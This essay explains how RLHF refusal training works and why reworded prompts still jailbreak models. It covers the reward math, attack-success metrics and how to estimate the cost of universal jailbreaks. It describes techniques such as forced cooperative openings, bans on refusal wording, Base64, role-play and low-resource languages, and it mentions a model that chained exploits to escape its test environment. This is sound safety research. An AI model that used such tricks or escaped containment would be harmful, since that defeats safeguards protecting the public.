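# RLHF as a defence against jailbreaks: its limits, its cost and its privacy problems

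## How human feedback trains a model to refuse

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers show people several answers to the same prompt and record which ones they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well. RLHF can make a chatbot better at following instructions. It can also teach a chatbot to decline requests for dangerous help, which is called refusal training.

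A model that has learned to refuse in this way may turn down a plainly worded request but grant the same request when it is framed as fiction. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Why rewording can undo a refusal depends largely on how each stage of training changes the probabilities of the model's answers.

### From raw text to a reward model

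A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict enormous amounts of existing text, much of it from the web. The resulting model predicts text well but does not reliably act as an assistant. It may follow a question with another question, for example, because that is a plausible continuation.

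The standard historical example of what comes next is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its pretrained model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three further steps. Contractors, about 40 of them, first wrote demonstrations: prompts paired with the answer a good assistant would give. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these. The model at this point, after the demonstrations and before any training on preferences, is the base model. (Elsewhere the phrase often means the pretrained model alone.)

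In the second step, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer. Comparing answers is often easier than writing good ones, which is much of the method's appeal. The researchers then built the reward model from a copy of a language model, replacing its last layer so that it produced one number for a prompt and an answer together.

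To get from pairs to numbers, they needed an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

When two answers have equal rewards, the predicted preference for each is 50%. A gap of 1 raises the prediction for the higher-reward answer to 73%, and a gap of 5 raises it to 99.3%. A prediction of exactly 100% would need an infinite gap. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't change the predictions. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to maximise the probability it assigns to the choices people made.

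Reward models are far from perfect at predicting which answer people prefer. When Ouyang and colleagues tested them against contractors whose judgments had not been used to train them, the models picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time.

The reward model learns whatever the raters preferred, safe or not, and InstructGPT's raters had instructions to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data. As a result, InstructGPT usually followed instructions, even when the result could cause harm. When explicitly asked for toxic text, it produced text much more toxic than GPT-3's. The researchers said that the same techniques could teach a model to refuse, but left that for later work.

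Anthropic published such work a month afterwards. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gathered two separate sets of comparisons. For the first, crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful answer. For the second they "red-teamed" the model, meaning that they tried to provoke it into harmful answers, and at each turn they marked the more harmful of two replies. Training then treated the other reply as the better one. (In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic turned to AI feedback for harmlessness, with a model making the comparisons.)

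The helpfulness and harmlessness data conflict. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, but a reward model trained on a mixture could favour helpful answers and polite refusals where each was appropriate. Language models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to red-team than those trained for both.

The researchers on that project thought a model could probably score very well on red-team prompts just by saying that it cannot answer. To do this, it only has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is easier to learn than being useful. This matters for jailbreaks because a model that relies on recognising harmful requests can fail to refuse the ones it doesn't recognise.

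### What the last step maximises

In the final step the developers train the language model itself, which reinforcement learning terminology calls the policy. The training aims to maximise

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the base model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of log(trained probability / base probability) over answers drawn from the trained model. The coefficient β (beta) sets how heavily training penalises the model for moving away from the base model.

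The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original model for two reasons. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without the penalty, the best possible policy would put all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. Far from that region, a high score may mean very little.

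The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty from the score. PPO then changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting the size of each update. InstructGPT's final version also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because RLHF alone had worsened its results on several standard language tests.

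### Why compliance never falls to zero

The objective has an exact solution for each prompt. Take one possible answer y and ask how the objective changes as its probability rises slightly. At the optimum, the gain in reward minus the extra KL penalty must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would improve the total. That condition fixes the logarithm of (trained probability / base probability) at r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

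trained probability of y = base probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating. The base model supplies the prior, exp(r/β) plays the part of the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. The result does not depend on where the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same optimum for training on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check of correctness replaces human preference.

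*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves the formula for the reward, which equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of trained to base probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the language model directly to the human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum, so the arithmetic that follows applies to it too.

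Suppose the base model complies with some harmful request 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time. Treat all compliant answers as having one reward and all refusals another, let refusal earn 5 more, and set β to 1. Since exp(5) is about 148.4, the trained probability of compliance is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 148.4) ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6%. Odds make it easier to see what happened. The base model's odds were 4 to 1 in favour of complying. Training divided them by 148.4, leaving about 1 to 37. That is a large change, though someone who sent the same prompt 26 times would have roughly an even chance of at least one harmful answer.

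Raising the reward for refusal makes compliance less likely but doesn't rule it out. A reward gap of 10 lowers the probability of compliance to about one in 5,500. For any finite gap, the factor exp(−gap/β) is positive, so multiplying a positive base probability by it can't produce zero. Base probabilities are always positive in practice, because a language model's output layer gives every token some chance.

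The best policy still complies occasionally, even though refusal always scores higher, because of the KL penalty. If compliance scores 0 points and refusal scores 5, a model that refused every time would score 5 minus a KL penalty of about 1.61, for a total of 3.39. The model that complies 2.6% of the time totals 3.42. Eliminating the remaining compliance would increase the penalty more than the reward.

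Giving forbidden answers a probability of exactly zero requires a different kind of rule. Korbak and colleagues describe one, a yes-or-no constraint that excludes every forbidden answer and leaves the others in their original proportions. This constraint is easy to write for a list of banned words. Applying it to harmful answers would require a test that never errs, and reward models make mistakes.

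At the settings developers have published, the leftover probability doesn't matter much by itself. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02. With a reward gap of 5, the optimum would then give compliance a probability of about 1 in 10^108. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected they could have dropped the penalty altogether. If real models sat at the optimum on every prompt, with a large reward gap in favour of refusal on every harmful one, nobody would ever see a jailbreak.

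So at least one of those conditions fails. The reward model may score answers to a prompt wrongly, which makes the target itself bad, or training may stop short of the target. PPO only approximates the optimum. It adjusts one shared set of weights using a limited sample of prompts, so the model's behaviour on any other prompt depends on how the training generalises. There is also some evidence that RLHF keeps a model fairly close to where it started. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as expected when the policy has changed only slightly. They suggested that training changed the policy in much the same way as drawing several answers from the original model and keeping the best. They said it was perhaps ill-defined to ask whether RLHF teaches new skills or only concentrates a model on behaviour it already had.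 The second description fits refusal rather well, though, because harmful answers become less likely but nothing in the objective deletes the knowledge behind them.

This is where wording comes in. Both the base probability and the reward gap belong to a particular prompt, and a reworded request is a different prompt. It may be one that the base model would almost always go along with, or one whose harmful answers look acceptable to the reward model. With β at 1, the formula gives these rates of compliance after training:

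| Extra reward for refusal | Base model complies 80% of the time | Base model complies 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 99% |
| 1 | 60% | 97% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.018% | 0.45% |

If the gap stays at 5, a rewording that raises the base model's compliance from 80% to 99% raises the trained model's from 2.6% to 40%. A rewording that leaves the base model's compliance at 80% but cuts the gap to 1 raises the trained model's to 60%. These numbers are invented, but the direction of each effect is correct. A smaller β would make the first kind of rewording nearly harmless, because the reward would outweigh the base model's tendency to comply. But if the reward model scores the harmful answer higher, a smaller β makes the trained model more likely to give it.

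### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and fine-tuning

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defences, defines a jailbreak as an attack that takes a harmful request the model would normally refuse and transforms it into another prompt. The attack succeeds if the model's response fulfils the intent of the original request. A human or machine judge therefore compares the response with the original request, not with the transformed prompt, which may look very different. If the model answers the transformed prompt but the response is useless for the original purpose, the attack does not count as a success.

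People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate adds invisible text to a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows the instruction. The recruiter asked for nothing improper, and the output is not dangerous in itself. The attack works because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions it should follow and data it should only process. It receives both as text and uses that text to predict the next token.

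Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection that shares its short title with the jailbreak survey, define a jailbreak by its target (the model's own safety training) and its goal (content the model learned to refuse). They define prompt injection by its method, which is to override the instructions of an application or its user with the attacker's text. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is prompt injection, though it breaks no safety rule. Persuading a model to give a harmful answer when there is no application around it is a jailbreak, though there are no instructions to override. Some attacks are both, as when text planted in a web page leads an assistant to write something its safety training forbids. Their definition of prompt injection also covers overriding text that a user types directly, so it is wider than the sense limited to hidden material.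 The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies jailbreaking under direct prompting attacks and puts indirect prompt injection in a separate class.

NIST also lists fine-tuning circumvention as a separate attack, in which the attacker trains the model further to remove its refusals. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged and relies on finding a prompt with which the existing model complies. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities of the model's responses, so the plain request may then be enough. The attacker needs either a copy of the weights or a service that lets customers train the model, so someone who has only a chat window is limited to prompts.

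## What robustness to malicious prompts means, and against whom

A chatbot can be safe in two senses. Let p(x) be the probability that it answers prompt x harmfully. Average-case safety requires the mean of p(x) to be low over the prompts people ordinarily send, while worst-case safety requires p(x) to be low for every prompt anyone could write.

A model can be safe on average and still fail reliably against an attacker. Suppose one prompt in ten million always produces a harmful answer and the others never do. The average rate of harmful answers is very low, but whoever finds that prompt can use it every time and can post it online for everyone else.

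RLHF mostly targets average behaviour, since it maximises the mean reward over whatever prompts the developers collected. Bai and colleagues wrote that they had essentially focused on the average case and had not addressed the worst case. They also worried that their methods might align models only "on the surface".

A low average rate of unwanted behaviour is less reassuring when a model has many users, because more queries mean more chances of hitting an unusually dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each of a set of test queries is to elicit unwanted behaviour, and uses those probabilities to forecast how the risk grows with the scale of deployment. Such forecasts work best when future queries resemble past ones, so they may be less reliable for jailbreaks, because people who write them try to send something the developer hasn't seen.

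Nobody can check every prompt, so evaluators attack a model and report the results. They use several metrics, and a model can look robust on one and weak on another.

### Attack success rate

The most common measure is the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is usually the share of an attacker's goals that were met, not the share of attacks that worked. A tester runs one or more attacks for each harmful request on a list, and a judge decides which answers count as harmful. With one attack per request, the two shares are the same. If the tester makes 400 attempts per request and counts the request as a success when any attempt works, the rate can approach 100% even when nearly every attempt fails.

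This has led to some bad comparisons. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for a rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that Huang's method sampled 392 answers per request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while the rival method sampled only one. To test the effect of repeated sampling without a jailbreak, they sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 plain requests and sampled 50 answers to each at a very high randomness setting. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by another team, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though with a different judge.

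The choice of requests also affects the results. That list of 160 includes questions that are fine for a model to answer, such as how paid subscriptions on adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests labelled as political activities and found only one where answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were fine. The 83% comes from the same list, so some of it is probably not harmful either.

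Finally, judges make mistakes, and they may make different mistakes on different models. If a judge catches a fraction T of harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction F of harmless ones, then on average

measured rate = T × true rate + F × (1 − true rate)

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally harmful models and still make one appear considerably safer. For example, two models might both give harmful answers half the time, with the judge right about 80% of each model's answers. If the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers (T) and 30% of its harmless ones (F), that model's measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. If T is 76% and F is 16% for the second model, its measured rate is 46%.

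### Success within k tries

Repetition is a legitimate thing to measure, provided the tester says how many tries there were. If one try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The model in the earlier example complied with a harmful request 2.6% of the time. With 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.974^100, or about 93%. The table applies the formula to three of the compliance rates worked out earlier.

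| Chance per try | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries | Within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018% | 0.18% | 1.8% | 17% |
| 2.6% | 23% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that every try is independent and has the same p. That is roughly right when someone keeps opening a new chat and sending the same prompt to a service that samples its answers at random. It is wrong under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so the hundredth answer is the same as the first. It is also wrong when the attacker keeps arguing within one conversation, because each refusal becomes part of the text the model is continuing and changes p. A provider that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests may stop the attacker long before the hundredth try. But an attacker who learns from each refusal and rewords the prompt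 can raise p, in which case the formula understates the danger.

If 2.6% is an average over many different requests, the share that succeed within 100 tries can be far below the 93% expected when every request has the same 2.6% chance per try. Suppose a tenth of the requests succeed 25.1% of the time and the rest succeed 0.1% of the time. The average is still 2.6%, but after 100 tries at each request, the attacker has probably succeeded on nearly all of the easy ones and fewer than a tenth of the hard ones, for an expected total of about 19%.

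Real models show this unevenness. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average of this chance across requests fell much more slowly, because a small fraction of requests had extremely low success rates. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attackers succeeded on every request within their budget. A single average success rate can't distinguish these situations, so a tester who wants to forecast the effect of repeated attempts needs the rate for each request.

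### Universal jailbreaks and the cost of finding one

All of this treats requests one at a time. Someone who wants sustained help with a weapon or a cyberattack has many questions, and would like a universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that works on most of them. Universal jailbreaks are especially worrying because people without the skill to find one can still use it.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, calls a technique universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the 72 harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). A technique that works on 70% of requests falls below this threshold but can still enable harm, and someone with only one question doesn't need a universal technique. A model could therefore have no universal jailbreaks and still be very easy to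 misuse, if a different technique worked on each request.

FAR.AI also estimates what a universal jailbreak costs to find. The estimate is roughly

price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

To take invented numbers, if each attempt cost two cents, one in every 200 candidates were a universal jailbreak, and each candidate took an average of 15 attempts, the search would cost $60. To save money, the imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on about a hundred to confirm that they are reliable. The researchers raise the cost estimate when the successful candidates are mostly variations on one idea, since an attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find.

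These prices are better for ranking models than for budgeting an attack. They cover what the model provider would charge an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, but not the attacker's time or the risk of losing an account. They also depend on how the attacker searches. For one model, the typical estimate was $3,300 if the attacker fully tested every candidate, but $393 if they screened candidates first. The models ranked the same under every set of assumptions Timm and colleagues tried.

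When testers find no universal jailbreak, they can only give a lower bound on the expected cost of finding one. If 1,000 randomly chosen candidates all fail, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 candidates of that kind would work. The bound covers only the kind of attack tested, and Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, which are written without feedback from the target. They left out adaptive attacks, which revise a prompt in response to the target's behaviour, because these cost too much to run at that scale. They also say that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. So the bound is least informative about the robust models it is used for. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, accordingly calls the leaderboard "a floor,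 not a clean bill of health".

The researchers used an automated judge to check whether the harmful answers were specific, relevant and usable in form, but they did not check whether the answers were correct. The judge missed 24% of the successes that human reviewers identified and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The researchers therefore probably undercounted jailbreaks, though some of those they counted may have produced answers that were confident but wrong.

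### Harmful probability behind a refusal

Every measure so far relies on answers that the model produced. Harmful reachability is the total probability that the model assigns to harmful answers to a prompt, whether or not anyone has seen one. It is the p in the repeated-tries formula and the 2.6% in the earlier example.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, tried to measure the probability of a harmful answer directly. An exact measurement would require labelling every possible answer and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones, which is impractical with tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step. They instead built a small tree of continuations, following at most the two most probable next tokens from each point and stopping after eight tokens, giving at most 256 branches. A judge model labelled the text at the end of each branch. The researchers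 then added up the probabilities of the harmful branches and treated the discarded ones as unknown.

They ran this on 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with four open models of between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Under greedy decoding, none of the four gave a harmful answer, so by that test they were equally safe. But the average harmful probability in the trees was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for each of two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. For a prompt with a probability of 0.211, ten random samples would give a 91% chance of at least one harmful answer, compared with 2% for a prompt at 0.002.

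One model accounts for the entire gap of two orders of magnitude. The other three are within a factor of two of each other. A few dozen ordinary random samples per prompt should reveal much of Mistral's 21%, so an evaluator wouldn't need a tree to notice it. The result is partly a warning against testing with greedy decoding and then deploying with random sampling.

The short tree is a more serious limitation. Eight tokens is about half a dozen words, so the judge can detect that a reply has started to comply but not whether it goes on to say anything dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues therefore checked the measure against full answers. They combined 30 of the behaviours with 18 jailbreak templates, sampled 100 completions for each combination, and had a separate classifier judge them. Prompts with a higher harmful probability in the tree produced harmful answers more often, with rank correlations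 between 0.53 and 0.73. These correlations are strong enough to help testers decide which prompts to try first.

The templates also changed which models looked worst. Qwen had looked fifty times safer than Mistral on the plain requests, but with the most effective of the 18 templates for each behaviour, the average harmful probability rose to about 0.91 for both Qwen models, against 0.78 for Mistral and 0.14 for Llama. Harmful reachability describes one prompt at a time, so a low value for a plain request is weak evidence that the model will resist a reworded one. Measuring it this way also requires the model's token probabilities, which the developer of a closed model has but most outsiders don't.

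### Evidence that preference training helps

Preference training makes models harder to misuse, though it doesn't make them safe in the worst case. After Bai and colleagues found that harmlessness training made models harder to red-team, Anthropic ran a larger experiment. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The crowdworkers did not know which model they were attacking.

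The models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), with four versions of each. The first was a plain language model with a single example conversation in its prompt. The second had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour in its prompt. The third used rejection sampling, generating 16 answers and keeping the two that a preference model scored as least harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF, using the same kind of preference model to provide the reward.

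The RLHF versions became steadily harder to attack as they grew, according to the preference model's scores, while the other versions showed no trend with size. Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack overall, though often because it gave evasive answers, and at the largest size RLHF matched it on these scores. However, RLHF had trained the assistant to score well with this kind of model, so a good result was partly built in. The crowdworkers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size for any version, but those ratings are noisy too. When reviewers re-rated a sample of the conversations, agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

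I would put more weight on the difference between versions than on the size trend.

RLHF and rejection sampling both lowered the average harmfulness of the answers, but the tail of the distribution still contained many harmful ones. The researchers also found a type of attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data, which was to ask the RLHF model to play a malevolent character. This worked because the model was helpful enough to comply.

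Current models rarely give harmful answers to plain harmful requests. Before trying any jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues sent four leading models 360 such requests, ten times each, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies was harmful. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. All 17 were technical requests that stated no harmful purpose. No model gave a harmful answer to any of the 180 requests with a clearly harmful aim.

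Refusal training alone doesn't explain these results. Anthropic's system rejected every request to Claude Fable 5 before the model generated anything, so the result of zero answers doesn't show how the model itself would have replied. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is more informative. Google's system rejected none of the 216 requests about radiological and nuclear material, explosives and cyberattacks before generation, and the model answered only one.

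Grok's 15 answers also show that a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it. When the researchers asked Grok 4.5 to classify the same 360 requests, it labelled 359 as harmful, counting any that it declined to classify. It therefore either labelled as harmful or declined to classify at least 14 of the 15 requests that it answered.

### Which attackers refusals can stop

How much jailbreaks matter depends on who is attacking. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that people worry too much about them. In their view, RLHF is good at protecting ordinary users but was never a workable defence against determined attackers. Their influential argument, which dates from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, covers RLHF and similar training but not separate filters on prompts and answers.

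They start from the premise that alignment has largely stopped chatbots from producing toxic text for unsuspecting users. GPT-3 could already write homework essays, they say, but it was too prone to offensive stereotypes to become a consumer product. RLHF made ChatGPT possible, and although users can still jailbreak it, they have to do so deliberately.

This has held up well for chat. In 2026, chatbots almost never give harmful answers to plain requests, which is consistent with this, even if filters helped. Narayanan and colleagues made an exception for more serious accidents, such as those autonomous agents might cause, where they doubted that a narrowly technical approach would be enough. That exception has become more important. In its announcement, FAR.AI mentions a developer's disclosure that an experimental model had chained together software exploits to escape its test environment.

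The next premise is that casual misusers, such as a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages, use products because they don't have the time or skill to install and modify an open model. A product can restrict settings that weaken refusals, scan for known attack strings, and block users who keep misbehaving. None of these defences has to be perfect, and alignment strengthens them by making misuse more trouble than it's worth.

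The assumption that casual misusers do only minor harm is weak. Timm and colleagues write that lone actors have used models to plan mass shootings and bombings, citing press coverage of a bombing in Las Vegas and of a lawsuit over shootings in Florida. The lawsuit's claims are allegations. Someone with no technical skill can still intend serious harm. Jailbreaking has also become easier for unskilled people in one respect, because many of the building blocks FAR.AI used are on public forums and in code repositories. Providers patch widely shared prompts, so copying one word for word often fails, and the user may need to adapt the underlying trick. That is still a barrier for casual users, but how large a barrier varies greatly by product. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold among the four models FAR.AI tested.

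The most controversial premise is that alignment is pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget. Narayanan and colleagues argue that a government can train its own model, and that a scammer or terrorist group can pay someone to remove the refusals from an open model by fine-tuning, and perhaps from a closed one too. Such groups don't need the best model, so the open models already released are enough for scams and disinformation. So society has to prepare for unaligned models anyway, by protecting likely targets such as social media and software.

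This is still right for tasks that an open model can do, as FAR.AI's own work illustrates. Its researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to draft many of their harmful requests and to produce the sample answers from which they built their marking criteria, and refusals in closed models did not prevent this.

But the strongest closed models are now more capable than the open ones, and some attackers want that extra capability. Narayanan and colleagues gave finding unknown software vulnerabilities as their example of something a government could do with its own model. Better models find vulnerabilities that worse ones miss, though, and few governments could train a model to match the best closed ones. The falling cost of training, which the essay mentions, makes any given level of capability cheaper to reach, but the leading developers keep improving their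 models. An attacker who needs the best model has to get past its safeguards, so the quality of those safeguards still matters.

Some evidence suggests that well-resourced attackers use commercial models. Timm and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 account of disrupting an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign as a case of a state using AI for cyberattacks. They also cite a 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of how Boko Haram uses frontier AI. These attackers may have had alternatives and chosen commercial models for convenience. But even if they didn't need these models, it would have been wrong to assume that they wouldn't use them.

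A closed model's refusals can probably only delay such attackers and make their attacks more expensive. If one provider's model refuses, they can try another's, so the expense depends on the most weakly defended model that is good enough for the task. If open models keep improving, abilities that only closed models have today will eventually be available without refusals. The advice to protect the targets therefore still holds, and the delay is valuable largely because it gives defenders time to follow it.

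## Conflicting goals and gaps in what safety training covers

A model's refusals delay an attacker less when a reworded request gets past them easily. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered two explanations in *Jailbroken* for why rewording works, and researchers still rely on both.

One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set refusal against the other two goals. For example, one type of attack dictates a cooperative opening for the reply. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and after such an opening a refusal would be an unlikely continuation. (This also hints at shallow alignment, in which safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply.)

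The other failure mode is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can learn to understand a form of input without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it. The main example in *Jailbroken* was Base64, a standard code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had apparently learned to read Base64 in pretraining, but its safety training probably contained no requests written in it.

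### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues tried 30 ways of presenting harmful requests, including leaving them unchanged, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They took their 32 main requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, so the developers had already worked on requests of this kind. The researchers labelled the replies by hand as refusals, harmful answers or unclear cases.

GPT-4 answered one of the 32 unchanged requests (3%) and Claude answered none. The most effective attack on each model combined several tricks and raised the rate to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. Every model answered each of the 32 requests under at least one of 28 attacks. The researchers then collected 317 more requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. GPT-4 answered 96% of these under at least one of the three best attacks, and Claude answered 99%.

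These models are long out of date, but the control experiments are still useful. Telling GPT-4 to begin with a cooperative opening worked on 22% of the requests, compared with 6% for a neutral greeting. Rules forbidding the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25%, and the reversed rules worked on none. There were only 32 requests, so these are differences of seven against two and eight against zero. Their exact sizes mean little, but their direction is consistent with the competing-objectives explanation.

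Claude v1.3 refused every request that used role-play, probably because Anthropic had trained it to. It also refused a harmless question presented in the same way, which suggests it had learned to reject the format. Jailbreaks in other formats still worked. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect any of the models' training data, so their evidence for both explanations, conflicting goals and gaps in safety training, is indirect.

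### Telling the two apart

Suppose a publisher trains a chatbot never to reveal the murderer in its new detective novel, and writes all the training examples as plain questions in English.

A chatbot is trained not to give away the endings of mysteries, but when a reader asks in Scottish Gaelic who the culprit is, it answers. This is mismatched generalisation: the chatbot learned some Gaelic in pretraining, but its safety training included no Gaelic questions that it should decline. Conflicting goals don't explain the failure, because asking in Gaelic doesn't make giving away the ending more helpful.

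Another reader asks, in English, for a short story in which the detective explains the case to a colleague. The publisher has also trained the chatbot to write whatever stories readers ask for, so this looks like a case of competing objectives. But the publisher's examples contained no stories, so a gap in coverage could produce the same result.

A third reader asks for a scholarly commentary on the plot in the style of a medieval theologian. This request fits both explanations, because the style is rare and a good commentary has to discuss the ending.

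The distinction matters mostly because it suggests different repairs. More training examples in Gaelic should fix the first case. In the second, the publisher also has to decide how much storytelling to give up, and a chatbot that applies this training too broadly will refuse to write detective stories at all.

If a model recognises a harmful request but answers it anyway, the cause may still be a gap in its safety training rather than a conflict between its goals. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found that changing only the language of a request can stop a model from refusing it, even when the model still recognises it as harmful. They put 385 harmful requests, each with a matching harmless one, into 18 languages and tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the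 models' internal activations.

The probes worked well in all but the languages with the least training data. They worked even in some languages where the models often complied with harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused 80% of the time in the best-resourced group of languages and 31% in a group containing Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. The activations carried information about harm, but too weakly along the direction associated with refusal. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so its success doesn't prove that the model "knew" a request was harmful. Mismatched generalisation can therefore occur because the model fails to represent the harm, or because it represents the harm but doesn't refuse.

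### Harmful requests in scholarly dress

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026) tested 31 models on harmful requests rewritten in five literary and scholarly styles, including theological debate, bureaucratic prose and stream-of-consciousness memoir. The researchers used a language model to rewrite requests from AILuminate, a public safety test, while keeping their harmful goals. Each rewritten text came with an analytical task, such as interpretation, that would bring out the hidden content if the model completed it. The attacks therefore used both conflicting goals and gaps in what safety training covers. Each attack was a single message, and the researchers didn't tailor it to the model or revise it after a refusal.

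The original requests produced harmful answers 3.84% of the time, and the restated ones about 55%. Theological debate was the most effective style at 64.7%, and memoir the least at 36.8%. The rate varied even more between models than between styles, with 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The 55% figure probably overstates the danger. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote, but they were given only the answer, not the original request, and were told to choose "unsafe" when uncertain. They could therefore label an answer unsafe even if it was useless for the original purpose, which isn't a successful jailbreak under the usual definition. The requests also varied in seriousness. Advice about elections had the highest rate, at 69%, though the rate for violent crime was 60%.

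I doubt that strict judging explains most of a rise from 4% to 55%, but the low scores also need careful interpretation. The benchmark tests only harmful requests, so a model that rejected every strange-looking text would get a perfect result. The researchers also tested the models through the providers' public interfaces, where separate filters may have blocked some requests.

### Requests in other languages

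The language gap has narrowed much more. According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), translating requests into languages with little training data used to get past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for well-resourced languages.

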